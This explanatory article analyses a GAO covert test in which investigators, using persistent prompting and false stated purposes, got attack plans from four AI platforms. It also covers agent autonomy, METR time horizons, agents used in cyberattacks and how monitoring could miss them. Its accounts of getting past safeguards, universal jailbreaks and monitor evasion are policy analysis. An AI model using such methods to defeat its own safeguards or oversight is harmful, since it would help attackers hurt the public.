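If a chatbot can already cut the time needed to plan an attack to less than a day, an AI agent can save at most those remaining hours. Walsh's warning that the risk grows as agents gain autonomy therefore makes more sense as a claim about effort and skill than about speed. GAO's investigators had to steer the conversation themselves. A capable enough agent could take a stated goal and produce a finished plan without further guidance.

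### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers a message and then waits for the next one, while an agent works toward a goal through a series of steps. The language model inside the agent drafts a plan and chooses a first step, such as searching the web or running some code. Ordinary software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which checks whether the step worked and chooses the next one. The loop continues until the model judges that the goal has been reached, the agent hits a limit on time or money, or it pauses for an answer from the user.

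GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on AI agents uses customer service to show how agents differ from generative AI. Generative AI can tell a customer where an order is, while an agent could also work with other software to process a return. GAO adds that there is no universally accepted definition of an agent, only a set of properties that make a system more or less agentic.

Autonomy is also a matter of degree. The same model can power an agent that asks permission before every action or one that works through the night without checking in.

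*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission to a US government standards centre, describes several ways agents differ from chatbots. Agents take actions themselves instead of only giving people information to act on. People have to read a chatbot's answers to use them, which provides some human oversight, but an agent may take many actions before anyone checks them. An agent can also save notes and files, which lets it resume a long job where it left off.

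The line between chatbots and agents is blurry. Hayum and colleagues point out that a chatbot that searches the web or runs code is already partway to being an agent.

### Did GAO test agents?

GAO's investigators apparently did not use autonomous agents. GAO says it submitted prompts to each platform, and the number of prompts suggests that people directed the work closely. If the 300-odd prompts that Walsh discussed with one company were all sent within GAO's 12 hours, investigators sent one about every two and a half minutes. Someone using an agent would have written far fewer, although the platforms may have done some agent-like work in the background, such as searching the web before answering.

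GAO's result could still serve as a baseline for a follow-up that uses the same scenarios and counts how often the investigators have to step in. If they got equally good plans with five interventions instead of 300, that would be direct evidence for Walsh's forecast.

### What an agent could take over

Much of attack planning is desk work, the kind agents do for legitimate users. Research is probably the easiest part to hand over, since it consists of searching, reading and comparing. An agent could also keep a schedule and revise it when something is delayed, whereas a chatbot can do that only if the user reports the delay.

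An agent can catch and correct its own mistake if the mistake contradicts something it can look up. It might have noticed, for example, that one of the maps in GAO's tests had roads in the wrong places. It would have had more trouble with the high walls at another site, which investigators found by going there.

An agent would leave most of the later stages untouched, because they still need somebody in the physical world.

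This boundary could move. GAO's spotlight on agents mentions self-driving cars, and drones that could find their own way to a wildfire and monitor it. But each does one fairly narrow job, and none could replace a person who has to improvise with their hands.

### The case for Walsh's forecast

GAO cautioned that the time needed to get a plan could vary with the user's experience, which implies that the user contributed something. An agent that chose its own next steps would rely less on that contribution, so people with less patience or less idea of what to ask could get plans as good as GAO's.

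Agents also allow more attempts at once. One person can keep up only a few demanding conversations at a time but could leave dozens of agents running. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on malicious use cites an academic study that found generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95 percent. Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. A 95 percent cut would let the same budget pay for 20 times as many messages.

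Running many agents in parallel matters less for bombings than for fraud, because a fraudster profits from every extra message, while someone planning a single attack needs only one good plan. For physical attacks, the main worry is that more people would try, and parallel planning affects that only indirectly.

The last part of the argument is that agents would give people fewer occasions to change their minds. Planning by hand takes repeated effort, and in each session a person might lose interest, get frightened or talk to someone. If 100 people each faced ten such occasions, with a 5 percent chance of giving up at each, about 60 would get through all ten. If an agent did most of the work and left only two occasions, about 90 would get through both.

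An agent also keeps planning by default until it finishes or somebody turns it off, whereas planning with a chatbot stops when the user stops typing.

But the extra 30 people in this example are the ones who would otherwise have given up, and they would still have to get through the physical stages without much help. Many would probably drop out there, in which case attempted attacks would rise by less than finished plans.

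Before GAO ran its tests, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued in a March letter to the head of GAO that agentic AI amplifies the activities of violent extremists by planning and adapting autonomously. The activities the letter listed were propaganda, recruitment and online influence, which all take place on computers. An agent could run a propaganda campaign from start to finish, but it can't do the same with a bombing.

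### Reliability over many steps

How much autonomy adds to the risk depends on how reliable agents are, because a long task gives them many chances to fail. If an agent has an independent 95 percent chance of completing each step of a 20-step task, its chance of completing the whole task is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent per step, it is about 82 percent.

Improving each step by four percentage points thus more than doubles the chance of finishing. This is why agents can seem useless for a long job and then, a model or two later, complete it most of the time. A test of today's agents could therefore be badly out of date within a year.

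Self-correction has the same effect as greater accuracy. An agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right on the first try and then fixes four out of five of its errors ends up with 99 percent right.

The calculation underestimates the agent's chance of success when somebody can correct a failed step, but it can also overestimate that chance because the errors may not be independent. An agent that misunderstands the task at step two may build the next 18 steps on that misunderstanding, and each could look fine on its own.

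Greater autonomy could make plans worse for a while. GAO's investigators read each answer as it came and could push back on poor ones. Letting an agent work alone saves that effort but removes a check on quality, and a novice who sees only the finished plan may not know which parts to doubt.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how much agents can do on their own. It gives them tasks that skilled people have also done and calculates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not the AI.

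In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, which is a rough assumption, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 0.5 to the power *t*/27. For 80 hours of work, a low reading of GAO's "weeks or months", that chance is about 13 percent. It would rise to 60 percent after two more doublings of the 27-hour figure, which would take about seven months at the current pace.

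Under the same model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, all of them very short. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since those at 50 and 80 percent already do.

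These projections apply to attack planning only if planning an attack resembles METR's tasks. One important difference is that an agent can't automatically check whether an attack would work, as it can by running tests on a program. In other research, METR found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

The November update points to the same weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a story in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like planning an attack, but all three require judgement that is hard to check.

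Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. He compares data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google with an estimate, extrapolated from METR's results, of a 26.7-hour horizon in September at an 80 percent success rate. By his figures, that estimate was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

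The gap may be smaller than it looks. One criticism that Naam answers is that some of the tasks the companies' staff gave to AI may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the internal horizons too short. An 80 percent success rate is also a standard for people who depend on the result, and an attacker might settle for much less.

An agent's time horizon for attack planning is probably well below 27 hours, though nobody has published a measurement. Walsh's forecast depends more on the trend than on the current level. Even if the horizon were 12 minutes and doubled only once a year, agents would still be taking over a growing share of the work.

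### Evidence from cyberattacks

Most of the evidence that criminals use agents comes from hacking. GAO published its technology assessment of AI in cybersecurity on 20 November 2026, two days after it released the covert tests. Walsh is one of the assessment's three listed contacts, so he probably knew its material on agents when he gave his warning.

GAO describes two incidents, both taken from industry reporting. In the one from June 2026, an attacker used several agents to develop malicious software that security products would miss. The agents looked for ideas in published research, tried them in a test environment and reported what they found. This is an example of the agent loop, with a person setting the goal and the agents running the experiments.

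In the February 2026 incident, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack and reportedly compromised several devices. GAO's description mentions generative AI but not agents, so the case is better evidence that AI can make up for missing skill than that autonomy adds to the danger. The attacker also relied on stolen passwords and on victims who had neglected basic precautions.

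GAO had already warned in its December 2025 spotlight on malicious use that combining generative AI with agentic AI could let systems carry out complex, open-ended malicious instructions. Its example, a system that writes and delivers phishing emails by itself, was much simpler than what the agents did in the June case.

AI developers report cases in which agents did even more. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes an intrusion in which attackers took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software provider. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) covers the company's broader claim that one person can now run an operation that used to require a government.

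Even when agents do "nearly all the work", the person directing them may still supply the skill that matters most, such as choosing the victim or noticing that the agents have gone wrong. If so, a novice with the same agents would do much worse.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents at various stages of cyberattacks. State hackers are usually skilled already, so their use of agents suggests that the technology saves them labour, but it is weaker evidence on whether agents can turn beginners into capable attackers.

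These cases don't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

They also don't show what the strongest models would make possible. The attackers in Anthropic's cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its more capable Fable and Mythos models appeared only in one case of illicit distillation, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This might be because the newer models have better safeguards, or because they have been on the market for less time.

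Agents also help defenders. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* describes a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which agents had to find and repair software flaws. They sometimes did this faster than human teams. Whether agents raise the overall risk from hacking depends on which side gains more, and a list of successful attacks doesn't show that.

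### Do the hacking cases carry over to physical attacks?

More autonomous agents would raise the risk only somewhat, because software suits agents unusually well. An agent that tries to break into a system usually finds out within seconds whether it has succeeded. If it fails, it loses almost nothing and can try something else.

Repeated attempts make up for a lot of unreliability. An agent that completes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time would succeed at least once in three independent runs about 74 percent of the time. A hacker can see which run worked, but someone with three different plans for a physical attack can't easily tell which one is sound. GAO needed a bomb squad commander, among others, to judge the plans it had.

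The financial incentives also differ. Shao's headline refers to more companies becoming worth hacking, presumably because a rational criminal wouldn't spend $20,000 on skilled labour to steal $5,000, but might if agents cut the cost to $1,000. People who plan mass killings aren't usually after money, so cheaper labour would change their behaviour less.

Still, an agent that can read security research and organise experiments can presumably read other material and organise a schedule. The Congressional Research Service also describes Thunderforge, a US military project to bring AI into operational planning, so the military evidently expects AI to help plan physical operations. But the military has trained staff to check the results and troops to carry out the plans, which a lone attacker lacks.

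The distinction between digital and physical attacks may matter less for GAO's economic harm scenario. GAO tested physical attacks on the electrical grid, but its cybersecurity assessment notes that attackers also threaten energy and water services through their computer systems. Someone who wanted to cause economic harm might choose hacking instead, and an agent could do far more of that work than of a physical attack. Hacking can't replace a bombing in the same way, so the evidence from hacking supports Walsh's forecast better for economic harm than for mass casualties.

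### Would anyone notice?

Long tasks give a company more chances to catch an attacker. If each of 20 steps had an independent 10 percent chance of being flagged, about 12 percent of runs (0.9²⁰) would go unnoticed. An agent that completes all 20 steps in 82 percent of runs would then finish unnoticed in only about one run in ten.

Running many agents at once makes detection even more likely. With three runs, the chance that the company flags none of them falls to about 0.2 percent. One flag may be enough for the company to suspend the account and examine everything else the user has done.

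Agents also leave a good record of their work. Hayum and colleagues note that agents typically produce visible reasoning as they work, which developers can review for signs of trouble. They also recommend keeping complete logs of each agent's actions and tool use. These records may include a plainly worded goal, since an agent needs one to work from, whereas a chatbot conversation may contain only questions.

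Many of the steps, such as reading about a city's roads or drawing up a timetable, look harmless and would give a monitor no reason to flag them. If 18 of the 20 steps had no chance of being flagged and the other two had a 10 percent chance each, 81 percent of runs would pass unnoticed.

The attacker benefits in this example because the chances of being flagged are low, not because they are unequal. If the average chance per step stayed at 10 percent, unequal chances would help the company. A single step that it was certain to flag would catch every run.

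Dependence between the steps is a bigger problem for the company. A monitor might recognize a disguised plot and flag every step, or miss it and flag none. If it recognizes one plot in ten, each step still has a 10 percent chance of being flagged, but 90 percent of runs pass unnoticed, compared with 12 percent if the 20 steps were flagged independently. Companies can reduce this problem by having a monitor review the whole task, because steps that look harmless individually may be harmful together.

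False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the steps in innocent work, it will flag about 18 percent of innocent 20-step runs. No company could suspend nearly a fifth of its honest customers. It would have to make the monitor less sensitive or act only after several flags, and either change would let more attackers through.

An agent may also refuse a task, but refusals are hard to compare between chatbots and agents. In a conversation, the model answers or refuses a request directly. When it works as an agent, much of what it reads is search results and its own notes, which come long after the original request. A low rate of harmful answers in conversation therefore doesn't guarantee the same rate over a long task. GAO similarly reports in its spotlight on agents that many existing ways of evaluating AI don't suit agents, because they ignore how agents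 interact with other systems.

Some of the most common advice about agents is of little use here because it depends on the user being honest. Hayum and colleagues recommend that people review an agent's actions at regular intervals and explicitly approve those with high stakes. GAO's cybersecurity assessment lists 16 options for policymakers, including human authorisation of consequential actions and restricting autonomous AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it. These are sensible protections against an agent that makes a mistake or falls under a hacker's control, but they do nothing when the person approving the actions is the attacker.

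That leaves the company that runs the model, if there is one. Hayum and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents that became popular in January 2026, as widely adopted but often insecure and easy to misuse. ABC News, citing the FBI, has reported that an open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions. If an open-source agent uses a commercial model, the model's supplier can still monitor the requests. If the model also runs on the attacker's own machine, no company sees any of the 20 steps, so the chance of being flagged is zero at each one.

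## How did the companies and Congress respond?

The four companies in GAO's tests run their own models, so they can change what the models refuse to write and close accounts. All four sent comments. Anthropic's take up six pages at the back of GAO's report, and SpaceXAI's take up one. In the passages reporters have quoted, no company denied that GAO got the plans.

The companies told GAO that they test their systems continually and have several layers of security to catch wrongdoing, ABC News reports. According to FedScoop, they generally pointed to their existing policies and noted that models make mistakes or that the technology can't stop every misuse.

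### The four replies

In its letter, which Mascaro quotes, Anthropic agreed that someone persistent enough can extract dangerous material from an AI system by lying about why they want it. The company wrote that "we take the finding seriously", but added that it could not verify GAO's results.

It isn't clear why Anthropic couldn't verify GAO's findings. GAO shared them with the companies on request, according to ABC News, and at least one company knew enough about GAO's prompts to sort more than 300 of them into categories. If that company was Anthropic, it had a lot of material to check. If not, Anthropic may have seen only a summary. Anthropic may also have meant something narrower, such as that it could read a plan but couldn't confirm GAO's judgement that the plan would work.

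Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models, FedScoop reports. It has a good case because GAO's design could not make the platforms comparable, but the objection barely weakens the main finding that all four produced a plan. GAO did not disclose which platform was which, so nobody can use its table to rank the companies.

In the most substantial part of its reply, Anthropic said that it assumes "any single protection can be defeated" and therefore layers several safeguards. Suppose that three layers each stop 90 percent of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, only one dangerous request in a thousand gets through. If every request that gets past one layer also gets past the other two, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer. Real safeguards fall somewhere in between, and a false story about the purpose of a request could get past several layers at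 once.

On all four platforms, including Claude, GAO's investigators got past the safeguards meant to keep them from obtaining a plan. A company might still notice the conversation a day later and call the police, which almost anyone else would consider a success even though it would be a failure by GAO's standard. The tests couldn't show whether anyone would have stopped an attack, because the investigators were never going to carry one out.

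Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and added, "we continue to improve our models". OpenAI also told ABC News that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT", Lichtenberg reports. In its comments to GAO, OpenAI said it welcomed the chance to respond to the findings, "as well as the work that remains".

The companies are right that GAO tested older versions, but if that were a full answer, no careful audit could ever count against an AI product. GAO needed months to check the plans, write them up without revealing anything dangerous and collect the companies' comments, and AI companies release new models faster than that.

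SpaceXAI said that it "continues to work diligently" to improve safety with each model release. Apart from its point about GAO's paid account, the reply was the least specific of the four, and it is hard to think of a test result that would contradict the quoted claim.

GAO did not change its conclusion. It wrote that AI providers "will continue to refine their safeguards", but that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous. The companies' objection has some merit here, because GAO knew what state the four platforms were in that spring, but dated its report October. The wording "in the state in which we tested it" would have been better supported.

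### Did the safeguards work?

The company that reviewed GAO's prompts found that about a third drew benign answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO still got the plans it was after. Both can be right, because the company counted responses to individual prompts, and a persistent user needs only some of the answers to put together a plan.

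The company's figures also depend heavily on what the tester asks. If GAO had asked another 300 harmless questions, benign answers would have risen from a third of the total to two thirds, and refusals would have fallen to a sixth, even though the safeguards were no different. A tester could just as easily raise the share of refusals by repeating a forbidden request.

The company seems to have classified the answers one at a time, while GAO judged them together. An answer about traffic in a city centre is harmless in itself and would belong in the benign third, but it could still contribute to an attack plan. The same might be true of some of the redirections, since a "less harmful" answer can still be useful to someone planning an attack.

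The effort it takes to get a plan would be a more useful measure than either count. Testing laboratories rate a safe by how many minutes it resists someone with tools. For an AI platform, the equivalent would be the number of hours or prompts that people of a given skill need, along with the share of them who give up. GAO's "less than 12 hours" is a crude version of this measure. It would be more informative if GAO had published the time and number of prompts for each platform.

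### What would refusing more cost?

The problem of motive that Walsh described makes it hard for the platforms to prevent misuse by refusing more requests. An engineer who protects substations and someone who wants to sabotage one both need to know how substations fail. The platform usually has only the user's own explanation to distinguish them, and Anthropic concedes in its letter that users may lie.

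Stricter refusals can hinder honest users more than attackers, because honest users are less likely to keep trying. Suppose a platform raises its refusal rate for ambiguous questions from 10 percent to 50 percent. Someone who asks once and gives up would then fail half the time instead of one time in ten. Someone who tries five wordings, each with an independent chance of success, would fail on all five only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵) under the stricter policy.

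The wordings wouldn't be fully independent, since a platform that refuses one version of a question is more likely to refuse the next. More importantly, five refusals in a row are evidence of bad intent, because most people with an innocent question don't rephrase it five times. A company that looks at the whole account, and not just the latest message, can use an attacker's persistence to help identify him without acting against someone who asked only once.

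OpenAI announced changes of both kinds on 30 October, two weeks after the date on GAO's report and nearly three weeks before the report became public. The timing doesn't show that GAO prompted the changes.

ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). When recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will also become more cautious with information that someone could misuse, according to the company's post as described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

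Other changes don't depend on the user's intent. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. This covers reconstructions of the attacks and detailed comparisons of how much harm they did. For users it predicts to be under 18, OpenAI is working on stricter limits that apply without any sign of violent intent, even if the question "appears harmless" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*).

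Users can't get around a blanket rule like this by lying about their reasons, because the platform no longer considers them. But the rule treats a historian, a journalist or a survivor of one of these attacks the same as an admirer of the attacker. A teenager who hunts with his parents or is writing an essay on the First World War may also run into the limits. Age predictions will sometimes be wrong, so some adults will get the teenagers' version.

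OpenAI is restricting these details even where other websites have them. Historians lose less because they can look elsewhere. Attackers can too, but the rule still addresses GAO's complaint, which was that the platforms put scattered information together quickly, not that they revealed secrets. Reconstructions and comparisons involve that kind of work, so a rule against them addresses the complaint better than a rule against individual facts would.

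OpenAI also wrote that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. The figure could mean that there are few dangerous users and OpenAI catches most of them, or that it catches a small fraction. It could also mean that most of the people it reports are harmless. Telling these apart would require knowing how many conversations the company reviewed and what the police found when they followed up. Those numbers would fit well in the regular safety reports that OpenAI plans to start publishing in early 2027.

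### Do newer models resist better?

All four companies say their products have improved since GAO tested them. This is quite likely true, but GAO could still get the same result if it repeated the tests.

If a user sends 300 prompts, each with the same independent chance of getting a damaging answer, the chance of getting at least one damaging answer falls surprisingly slowly as the safeguards improve.

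| Damaging answers | Chance of at least one in 300 prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 prompts | 95% |
| 1 in 200 prompts | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 prompts | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 prompts | 3% |

A company that cut its rate of damaging answers from one in 100 to one in 200 could truthfully report a large improvement, but a tester like GAO would still usually get a damaging answer. The rate would have to fall tenfold before the tester usually failed. The real odds would differ because a plan takes several such answers and a tester learns from each refusal.

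The most useful evidence would be results from the same kind of test on models released since the spring. These might come from a government institute or from a system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests of a new model. Neither the replies reporters have quoted nor OpenAI's October announcement includes such results. The announcement describes a policy change that was due to take effect only over the following weeks, and it gives no measurement of how well the policy works.

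Fixing one gap in an AI model's safeguards evidently does not close all the others, although it may make the next one harder to find. Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* describes earlier work between Anthropic and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a team of government scientists. The scientists found tricks that got around Claude's safety mechanisms, and Anthropic said it had patched them. GAO began its tests later, and its investigators used common techniques to get past the safeguards on Claude and the other platforms.

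GAO could repeat its tests, but it would need new prompts. A company that has seen the old ones can block them, or close variations on them, without getting better at stopping a new attacker. The investigators would also need about as much time as they had in the spring, and the same freedom to try whatever they liked.

Even then, four more tests might not settle the matter. Suppose the new versions blocked three of four attempts, after none were blocked in the spring. If nothing had changed and the five successes had fallen at random among the eight attempts, the chance that all four spring attempts succeeded would be 4 in 56, or about 7 percent. The result would be encouraging, but researchers don't usually accept odds like that as proof. Ten attempts on each platform would be far more informative than one and would begin to show which company's safeguards were better.

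### Hassan's hearing

Senator Hassan, who requested the report, said on the day of its release that the threat to public safety from AI "is no longer theoretical". Democrats are due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and she is expected to chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. She told reporters that one of her first hearings there would cover the risks of AI and ways to make it safer. She promised to hold it early in the new Congress but gave no date in the remarks reporters have quoted.

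Hassan also said that if Congress does not act, "it is a question of when — not if" someone will use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. That leaves open how urgent the problem is, because it would be true whether the yearly chance of an attack were low or high. If the chance were 2 percent a year, it would take about 35 years before an attack was more likely than not. At 30 percent a year, it would take two.

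The definition of a major attack also matters. Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI in planning mass shootings. If those shootings count, the first such attack has already happened, and Congress should be asking whether AI made a difference to it.

Her description of a terrorist who logs on and leaves within 12 hours with "a concrete playbook" is close to what GAO found, but it assumes the terrorist would be about as good at this as GAO's investigators.

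GAO made no recommendations, so Hassan will not start with a list of measures that her committee could turn into a bill. That may be for the best, because four tests can show that there is a problem but are a poor basis for choosing between remedies, and GAO didn't test any remedies.

A hearing could, however, bring out facts that GAO could not collect. Only the companies know how many of their users ask for help with an attack, how many give up after a refusal, and how long it usually takes to suspend those who persist. Senators could also ask whether any of the four companies reported GAO's investigators to the police. The investigators posed as ordinary users while drawing up plans for terrorist attacks, so their work was a fairly realistic test of the companies' monitoring.

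The House has been examining AI and national security for longer, mostly focusing on hacking. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the House Homeland Security Committee on their advanced cyber models (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026). The committee's chair, New York Republican Andrew Garbarino, had been holding private discussions with technology executives, and the committee had held several hearings on what generative AI means for national security, including cyberattacks by foreign states.

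In the same week as the Axios report, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill that sets out a federal framework for AI. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January lapses and has to be reintroduced. The change of majority will also cost Garbarino his chairmanship. Hassan may therefore find it easier to hold a hearing soon than to pass a law.

### What federal testing covers

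The US government already tests AI models for dangerous abilities, mainly through the Commerce Department's CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the department since August 2024. In May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (the maker of Grok, since renamed). All four companies in GAO's tests are therefore part of the programme, although Google and xAI joined only in the spring, when GAO ran its tests. CAISI has also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's policies, according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*.

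CAISI's scientists see far more than GAO did. Rozen and Godoy report that Anthropic has given the scientists unreleased models and documents about known weaknesses, and Google promised access to its proprietary models and data. This access makes it easier to find a flaw before the public can exploit it. GAO's approach was better for finding out what a paying customer can get from the finished product, with the company's filters and account monitoring in place and nobody at the company expecting a test.

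The two also looked at different dangers. CAISI concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks". Rozen and Godoy give the examples of cyberattacks on American infrastructure, chemical and biological weapons, and corruption of the data companies use to train their models. Their examples don't include homemade bombs or physical attacks on the electrical grid. CAISI is also writing guidelines to help critical infrastructure providers test their own AI systems, but these tests would not protect the providers against an attack with a rifle or a drone.

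One reason for those priorities is that a biological weapon could kill many more people than a car bomb. Another is that making one takes knowledge few people have, so a model that supplied it would make more of a difference. But bombings and shootings are much more common, and a programme that covers only the worst cases may miss the attacks people are most likely to attempt.

Government testing has covered conventional bombs in the past. CyberScoop describes an earlier project with the British government that aimed to stop models from giving step-by-step instructions for bombs, as well as for chemical and biological weapons. The developer supplied prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without safeguards. Testers can use an unsafeguarded version to find out what the model can produce, then see how much of it the safeguards block.

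A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers the kind of planning GAO tested.

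Tests that leave out homemade bombs might still indirectly protect people from them. Government researchers who worked with Anthropic found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of request. Fixing such a flaw should make it harder to get instructions for a bomb as well as for a virus. The benefit could be much smaller if a company strengthens only its biology filters, since the jailbreak would still work as well as before for other requests.
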